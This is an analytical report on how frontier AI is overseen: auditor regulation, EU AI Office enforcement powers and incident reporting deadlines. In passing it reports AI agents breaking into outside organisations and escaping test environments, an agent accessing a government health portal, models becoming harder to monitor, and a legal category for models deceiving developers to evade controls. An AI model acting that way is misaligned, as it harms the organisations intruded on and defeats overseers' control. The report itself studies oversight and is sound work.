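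Illinois requires a compliance audit, which does not have to judge whether a developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk are adequate. The Act requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses those thresholds but does not set them. An auditor must report any material deviation from the developer's own thresholds, but has no corresponding duty to report that it thinks a threshold is recklessly high.

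California took a different approach with two laws enacted on 9 September 2026. One of them, Senate Bill 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the bill's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for designation and procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity. As in Illinois, the company being assessed may pay the auditor, provided the fee does not depend on the result.

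Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. Developers may still have a reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

An earlier draft of the law would have created a state commission to develop two sets of standards for auditors, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The more demanding set could have given auditors a public basis for judging adequacy. The enacted law omits the commission and its standards, and leaves the Government Operations Agency to consult working groups and consider existing standards.

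The second law, Assembly Bill 1405, regulates AI auditors more broadly. According to its official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out the audits the law covers without registering. People can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the responsible agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

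AB 1405 also became weaker on at least one point before it passed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The digest of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore be lenient in the hope of being hired, then apply for a job once the audit is over.

Illinois will require audits but will not approve the auditors. California will not require frontier developers to hire the auditors it approves. The first Illinois audits could take place a year before California's registry has to open.

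### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers have promised more continuous access than either state requires. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's access agreements followed later that year, though partly because of the White House Accord, which also calls for an external auditor.

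An embedded evaluator could notice a change within days that an annual auditor would find months later, if at all, which would provide some of the continuous oversight that AAL-3 calls for. But an evaluator with no stated criteria to apply and no right to publish cannot give outsiders any assurance, despite having access. These arrangements also depend on the company's continued consent, which it may be least willing to give when the evaluator finds something serious. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may also come to share their assumptions. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about deferring too much to the company under scrutiny.

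### Whether auditors can be independent

The usual objection to private auditing is that the audited company pays for it. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Frontier AI is especially exposed to this problem because it has so few developers. An auditor paid $1 million by each of four developers would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

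The rules in Illinois and California stop a developer from paying more for a favourable report, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can switch to a more accommodating one the following year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this. They also propose disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit. They consider research into alternative ways of funding auditors urgent and have not settled on one.

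Developers could pay into a common fund from which a public body hires and assigns auditors. This would stop developers from dismissing critical auditors, though the public body would need enough expertise to choose well. Auditors also need a legal right to see developers' records, because even evaluators that take no money from developers still depend on their goodwill for access. Illinois has created a duty to provide access but lets the developer choose the auditor.

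Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the companies that Illinois covers. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit at AAL-2 would cost 0.2% of revenue. Homewood and colleagues worry more about smaller companies, because some costs stay the same however narrow the review is. They also count the time that managers, lawyers and engineers spend on it. Audits also create a risk of leaks, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Access controls and records of which files a reviewer opens reduce that risk, but the deeper audits that could detect deception also expose the most sensitive material.

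The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve than the funding problem. A frontier audit can require expertise in machine learning, biology, cybersecurity and corporate governance, and few organisations have all four. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation organisation, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a lead auditor with specialist subcontractors. These arrangements would use existing experts more efficiently but would not increase the number of experts.

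Accreditation would help customers tell competent auditors from incompetent ones. Brundage and colleagues propose graded certificates with endorsements for particular specialities. In the short term, though, strict entry requirements would worsen the shortage of auditors. Long cooling-off periods would too, because some of the people best able to audit a frontier developer have recently worked for one. Illinois avoids this problem with a broad competence requirement, but it lets developers judge initially whether an auditor meets it.

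Even a competent and independent auditor can follow procedures and miss larger problems, as critics have long said of financial auditors. Compliance reviews encourage this because it is easier to check that a risk assessment has a signature than to judge whether its reasoning is sound. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests, change the scope when something looks wrong and search for weaknesses as an attacker would. That freedom makes audits harder to compare and gives developers more grounds to dispute the findings, so it works best when someone else can check the auditor's judgement.

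One proposal is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. This non-profit body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also read the unredacted reports and could inspect the audits themselves.

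Lawmakers have begun to consider similar ideas. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers. Virginia has ordered its officials to study whether such a system is feasible. California's registry is a more modest version. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysis reported an official estimate that the scheme, as drafted in July 2025, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

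An overseer would address lenient auditing more directly than disclosure rules do, because it could bar an auditor who approved a bad safety record from working. This would not solve the problem completely. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest despite the reforms that followed Enron. An overseer of AI auditors would also need to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the developers.

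## How market surveillance works after release

An auditor can examine a developer only if the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to hire one. A market surveillance authority can check any product already on sale without being hired, regardless of any certificates the product has.

Market surveillance comes from the law on ordinary goods. Suppose a manufacturer starts selling a kettle after a laboratory has tested and certified it. A year later, the factory switches to a cheaper cable. The certificate is still genuine, but the kettles now on sale differ from the one tested. An authority might discover this by following up a customer's complaint, testing a few kettles bought from shops or inspecting the factory. If the new cable is dangerous, the authority can order the manufacturer to correct the fault or take the kettles off the market.

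The EU AI Act applies the EU's market surveillance regulation to AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, any mention of a "product" in that regulation now includes every AI system the Act covers. To account for software, the article also lets authorities use some of their powers remotely, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal.

### Three kinds of check

The AI Act provides for three kinds of check after release, and each has a different object.

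Providers carry out post-market monitoring themselves. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still complies. For example, the maker of software that ranks job applicants might track whether the software has begun to reject more older candidates. Where relevant, the provider must also look at how its system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must include its monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan, three months before the main high-risk rules apply. Monitoring can reveal problems that no test before release would have found, but it relies on the provider to gather and interpret the data.

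In market surveillance, independent national authorities check AI systems after they go on sale. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament research note, contrasts this with the work of notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems before sale. Market surveillance authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.

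The third check concerns general-purpose AI models, which many systems run on. Only the Commission supervises the providers of these models, through the AI Office.

The Digital Omnibus complicated this division in July 2026 by having the AI Office supervise some AI systems as well. The European Commission's *Article 75* makes the office responsible for systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines, and for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The second group has exceptions, listed in the amended article, such as systems in regulated products and those provided by law enforcement authorities. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that another company builds on the same model.

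| | Post-market monitoring | Market surveillance | Model supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | High-risk AI systems | AI systems on the market | General-purpose AI models |
| Who acts | The provider | National authorities, or the AI Office for the systems assigned to it | The AI Office |
| Main evidence | The provider's performance data | Documents, tests and inspections | Replies to information requests, then evaluations |
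| Power over the provider | None | Can inspect premises and order corrections | Can demand information and access, and request measures |

The AI Office's powers depend on whether it is examining a system or a model. For a system, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* lets the Office's officials enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company obstructs them. The articles on models give them no power to enter premises. Inspections must also take place inside the EU, so officials could not enter the San Francisco offices where Anthropic keeps its staff and records.

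### From a question to a recall

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice. It reserves its three formal powers, set out in Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the Act, for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

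**Information requests.** Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand the documents that a provider must keep under the Act, along with any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The reply is still the company's own account, but it carries more weight than a blog post about the same model because the company can be fined for misleading the regulator.

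**Evaluations.** The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself if the information it received is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API (which lets software query the model) or other means, including source code. If a provider's reply gave a refusal rate like Astra's 91.5%, the AI Office could use this power to rerun the test or try its own jailbreaks.

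Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with certain obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk in talks before the request, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the three powers as an escalating sequence and compares the commitments to those in EU competition law, where a company can settle a case without a finding that it broke the rules. The second power has the strictest condition, because the Commission can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Its separate power to request compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation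 and copyright, but not to the safety and security duties in Article 55. The AI Office would therefore normally have to evaluate a model before it could make the developer strengthen its safeguards. Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, but the Commission would struggle to show that a recall was "necessary and appropriate" without similar evidence.

As with other products, outsiders can prompt a check. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a complaint tool for the public and a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. A third channel serves "downstream" companies, which build products on another company's model. These companies may be the first to notice that a model no longer matches its documentation. Mondaq points out that a well-supported complaint from such a company could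 give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first information requests that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone out. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about the AI Act's enforcement that weekend.

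One set of requests, on safety and security, asked developers how they protect their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The other set concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Borak and others, however, apply the figure of 30 to both sets together.

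The Commission had good reason to ask about training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries of their training data. Some much smaller developers had, and four of the five summaries they assessed passed. A regulator can spot a missing summary remotely, but would find it much harder to judge from written answers whether a developer monitors its models well.

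The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Under Article 75a, which applies to AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined if it answers and misleads the AI Office. Article 91, which applies to models, has no such exception, so the provider must supply the information.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients and stresses that a request does not establish that its recipient broke the law.

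### Questions about the summer's incidents

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. Over the summer, both companies' agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent the requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August, so the questions may not have been new.

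More specific questions followed on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. According to another account, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

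Virkkunen told journalists that the AI Office had asked again because the companies' incident reports did not give an overall picture and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. This is a serious weakness in supervision by questionnaire, because the threat of a fine can discourage a company from hiding an incident but can't make it report one it never noticed.

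Some news reports, including Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, already called this an investigation, which was premature if they meant a formal one. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes information requests as a preliminary step, and the Commission was still describing them that way in December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

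Any proceedings may take a long time. Christoph treats the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The same law also lets the Commission examine AI products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images linked to its Grok tool, seven months before it could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

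### When a product changes after the inspection

Most frontier models are hosted, meaning they run on the developer's computers and customers use them over the internet. Unlike the maker of a kettle that is already on a shelf, the developer can change a filter, the standing instructions or the model itself overnight, without releasing anything under a new name. An authority that tests a hosted system in March therefore cannot assume that customers are using the same system in April.

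This also affects what evidence an inspector can keep. An inspector who buys a kettle can test it again if the manufacturer disputes the result, but one who queries a hosted model keeps only a record of its answers, and the version that gave them may no longer be available. Article 75a partly solves this by letting the AI Office order companies to retain data and documents about the AI systems it supervises. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention a similar order for models.

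Legal deadlines can also depend on what counts as a new model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Newer models have had to comply since that earlier date. If a developer has altered an older hosted model many times since then, someone has to decide whether it is still the same model. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen responded to doubts about whether the Act can keep up by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Providers are therefore responsible for changes after release, but a supervisor still has to find out about those changes.

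Authorities can enforce a recall more easily for a hosted model than for a physical product. A manufacturer may never recover every faulty kettle, but the developer of a hosted model can switch it off for everyone at once. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut access to two of its models in June 2026 to comply with an American national security order. A recall order would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, although releasing a model openly does not exempt its developer from the duties on systemic risk.

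### Does the Act reach models that are not on the market?

Market surveillance is designed for products that are already on the market. Frontier developers also run models internally, sometimes for months before release, and the summer's break-ins happened during internal testing. The main legal dispute of the AI Office's first months is whether it can act on those break-ins.

The argument against the Commission starts from two passages in the AI Act, which gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) cites. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Under Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble, the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for "research, development and prototyping activities" before they go on the market. The provider has to comply once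 it places such a model on the market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one the company has put into service.

The Commission does not claim to supervise all internal work. An official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, accepted that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the case of Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

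Scannell's argument about escapes is more convincing. The recital depends on whether a provider has placed a model on the market, and an accident does not seem to count as doing so. If a prototype kettle set fire to the building next door, the building's owner could sue, but the fire would not put the kettle on the market. The laboratory comparison explains why somebody should have authority over such accidents, but it does not show that the AI Act gives that authority to the Commission.

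The Commission has other arguments. Article 2(6) fits a commercial model badly, because its developer intends to sell it and did not build it solely for science. Some duties also begin before release. For example, a provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. And if any of the models involved was already on sale in the EU, a passage about models "before their placing on the market" would protect its provider much less. The November question about which models were involved could therefore matter to the legal case as well as to the safety one.

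Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that the Commission's broad reading could trigger its first legal clashes with the companies. Even if the Commission wins on the official's theory, it would gain authority over an internal model only after the model had escaped and affected the EU market, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally without giving the AI Office a reason to step in, as long as nothing escaped. The risk-assessment theory would allow earlier action, but the research exemption is a more direct obstacle to it.

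### Staff, access and national readiness

The AI Office is small for the job. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that, before the enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Christoph cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, though the two figures may not count exactly the same jobs.

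A single evaluation can take a lot of work. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy cyber range. The AI Office can draw on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts and on its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. But Christoph considers the supply of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models even thinner than the office's own staff, and auditors recruit from the same group. The Digital Omnibus added to the office's workload by assigning it many AI systems. It also lets the office recover its costs from companies in non-compliance cases involving those systems, which could ease the pressure on its budget.

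Access to models has also been a problem. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 the Commission depended on what companies offered. OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. After four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, the Commission still had no access to that model, although AISI had already tested it. Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. In July, Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) still described the EU as relying on negotiated access.

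Since August, the Commission has been able to require access to a model for an evaluation. The law does not provide the computing power, secure facilities or skilled testers an evaluation needs. The Commission must adopt detailed rules on how evaluations work and how it selects experts. A regulator with access to a model that can break into well-defended networks becomes a target itself. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect such access, its spokesman gave no specifics.

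Until the AI Office can test models routinely, it will mostly be checking what developers say about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. The signatories campaign for strict enforcement, but Virkkunen's account of the missing incidents supports their point.

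Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their national authorities and a single point of contact each, but by March 2026 the European Commission's list included contact points for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin. The Commission had already acknowledged the delays when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, and in its announcement of enforcement in the summer it still urged governments to designate their authorities and give them adequate resources. Because the high-risk rules were postponed, countries have until December 2027 to prepare for the largest part of the work. But the bans on certain AI practices and the new transparency rules already need national enforcement. If a prohibited system harms someone in a country with no working authority, there may be nobody there to investigate.

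### What the United States and Britain use instead

No US federal agency has a standing duty to check general-purpose models after release, as the AI Office does. Federal agencies use broader laws instead. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, formally demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny. This resembles the AI Office's first step, but consumer protection law has no list of safety duties for frontier models that the commission could use to judge the answers. The national security order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models shows that the federal government can act much faster than a market surveillance authority. However, such an order is meant to protect national security and does not establish whether a product meets a published standard.

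In Britain, technical expertise and legal power sit in different bodies. AISI has tested more frontier models than the Commission has, but it depends on developers' cooperation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has spent two years supervising the developers of general-purpose models. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports the ICO's finding that many developers do not know well enough whether their training data contains personal information.

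Ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have committed to improving their data protection practices, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*. The ICO has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent tests and uses of AI agents. The ICO's authority comes from the use of personal data, which begins during training, so it does not depend on when a model reaches the market, a question disputed in Europe. But the ICO can judge only how a developer handles that data, and a model that complies fully with data protection law may still be able to break into a company's network.

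## Incident reporting duties and deadlines

The AI Office learned of some of the summer's incidents from the press. It already had the power to question the companies involved, but a regulator can't ask about a failure it doesn't know about. Incident reporting addresses this problem by requiring companies to report failures to the regulator.

Incident reports also provide evidence that tests cannot. Testers check for failures they have anticipated, in conditions they have set up, whereas an incident shows what a system did among real people and computers. This evidence can improve later tests, as it did when AISI based its supply-chain scenarios on past incidents. However, a first report is only the company's account of what went wrong, and the authority may receive it before anyone knows the cause.

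### What happens to a report

If an AI system that runs a city's water pumps malfunctions and destroys several of them, the main reporting rules under the EU AI Act are in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems.

The trigger is a "serious incident". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

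- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The category affects the deadline. If the damage to the water supply is irreversible, the provider has two days to report it. If engineers restore the supply the next morning, the provider might argue that the disruption was reversible and that the ruined pumps count only as harm to property, which would give it 15 days. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of judging seriousness consistently as a key problem with these rules.

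The provider must file the report, but the water company that uses the system (the "deployer" in the AI Act) will probably notice the failure first. Article 73 counts the days from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that waits a day before telling the provider may use up half of a two-day deadline. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, explains that the duty passes to the deployer if the deployer cannot reach the provider, for example because the provider has not answered within 24 hours.

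The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office for systems it supervises. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, which is sensible because nobody is likely to understand the cause within two days. The article does not list what a report must contain. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but it published only a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

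After filing, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A company's natural response is to patch the system immediately, which may destroy the evidence. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, but Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the report.

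Under Article 73, providers of listed high-risk systems report only breaches of fundamental rights if another EU law already requires them to report incidents in an equivalent way. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the start date as 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and later. Because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, providers may have little to report under it before then.

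### Definitions and deadlines compared

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have a separate duty to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The clause sets no deadline in days, so a provider and the AI Office could disagree about whether a report was late.

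The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives signatories firmer deadlines. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory has two days to report that its model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 73 has the same two-day limit but no separate category for cybersecurity breaches. The Code also asks signatories to prepare for incidents in advance. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the early signs of an incident are often scattered across a company and easily overwritten by the time it notices the incident.

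California's Senate Bill 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
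- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

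This definition leaves out some events that most people would consider serious. If a thief copied the weights of a model as dangerous as Astra, the theft would not be a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. Attorney General Rob Bonta described OpenAI's 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control", but under SB 53 a loss of control has to cause death or bodily injury to count under that heading. A state can therefore sue over incidents that its own reporting law might not have required the company to report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

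The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in force from 1 January 2027, copies California's four categories almost word for word but gives developers much less time to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts New York's 72-hour limit with California's 15 days.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
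|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Provider to the national authority, or to the AI Office for some systems | 15 days after awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
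| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Provider to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Signatory to the AI Office | Depends on the harm, such as 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Injury from tampering with or theft of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; injury from loss of control; dangerous deception of the developer | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
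| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds as California | Frontier developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did |

A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms or is likely to harm the collective interests of people in several member states. In both American states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

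The EU's definition is broader than the American one in most respects. A single death caused by a high-risk system is a serious incident, as is a serious breach of people's rights that injures nobody. But California and New York have the clearer rule about models that a company is still using internally. Their reporting forms must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so lawmakers plainly expected such reports. In the EU, whether anyone had to report the summer's break-ins under Article 55 depends on whether the AI Act applies to them, which is disputed.

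California and New York apply their reporting duty to every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including developers too small for the rules on publishing safety frameworks. Both states let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, if the state has approved that rule. Only New York would still require a copy of each federal report.

### When the clock starts

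A short deadline can still allow a long delay, because it usually runs from when the company discovers the incident. For example, one case involved OpenAI and access on 18 June 2026 to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it occurred.

None of the laws in the table governed this case. New York's was not yet in force, the AI Act's duty for high-risk systems concerns incidents in EU member states, and access to a website is not by itself one of California's four kinds of incident. But its dates can show how the different reporting deadlines work.

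If companies had to report within 15 days of an event, OpenAI's deadline would have been 3 July, weeks before it knew about the event. If they had 15 days from discovery, the deadline would have fallen between 16 August and 15 September, depending on when in August OpenAI discovered the event. Its notice would have been on time only if it did so on or after 26 August. If they had 72 hours from discovery, the deadline would have been 3 September at the latest, and the notice would have been at least a week late.

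The event therefore went unnoticed for between 44 and 74 days, and no deadline that starts at discovery can shorten that period. Such a deadline may even favour a company with poor monitoring, since a company that discovers fewer incidents has fewer deadlines to meet. A deadline that starts at the event would not work either, because a company cannot report what it doesn't know. Authorities could instead require every report to state when the event began, when the company discovered it and when the company reported it. They could then see how long discovery took and question companies that are repeatedly slow. California's law requires the form to ask for the date of the incident but not the date of discovery.

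The word "discovery" can also cause disputes. A developer might find strange entries in its logs on 1 August and conclude only on 25 August that they record a critical safety incident. California's law does not specify which date counts. New York's law addresses this by adding a second reporting period, which starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The law joins the two periods with "or" and does not specify which one prevails when they give different dates. But the second period would have little purpose if a developer could avoid it by taking longer to reach a formal conclusion.

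Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. If it is still unsure, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. This deadline prevents a slow investigation from delaying the report indefinitely, and it is realistic because the first report may be incomplete.

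An authority can help other potential victims only if it hears about an incident early. But a report filed after three days will contain more guesses than one filed after 15, and the engineers who write it may be the ones trying to contain the problem. It therefore makes sense to ask for a brief warning first and details later. California and New York both let developers amend their reports, but neither requires them to.

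### Why incidents go unreported

Some incidents go unreported because the company never noticed them. A legal duty to report does little about these unless another rule requires adequate monitoring.

Sometimes a company notices an event and decides that it does not qualify as a reportable incident. The more a definition depends on judgement, the easier this is. Two careful lawyers could disagree, for example, about whether deception by a model "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Agarwal and Nene found in 2025 that in most jurisdictions AI incident reporting lacked legal mandates, shared categories of incident and systematic procedures.

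Developers also have a financial reason not to report incidents. A report may lead to a lawsuit, bad publicity or an order to change a product, while an incident that nobody else knows about may cost the company nothing. New York can fine a large developer for failing to report, but the fine deters only if the authority can find out about the incident some other way. California and New York therefore both let the public report incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal that takes confidential submissions from the public and from developers. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so a report from the public could go unread.

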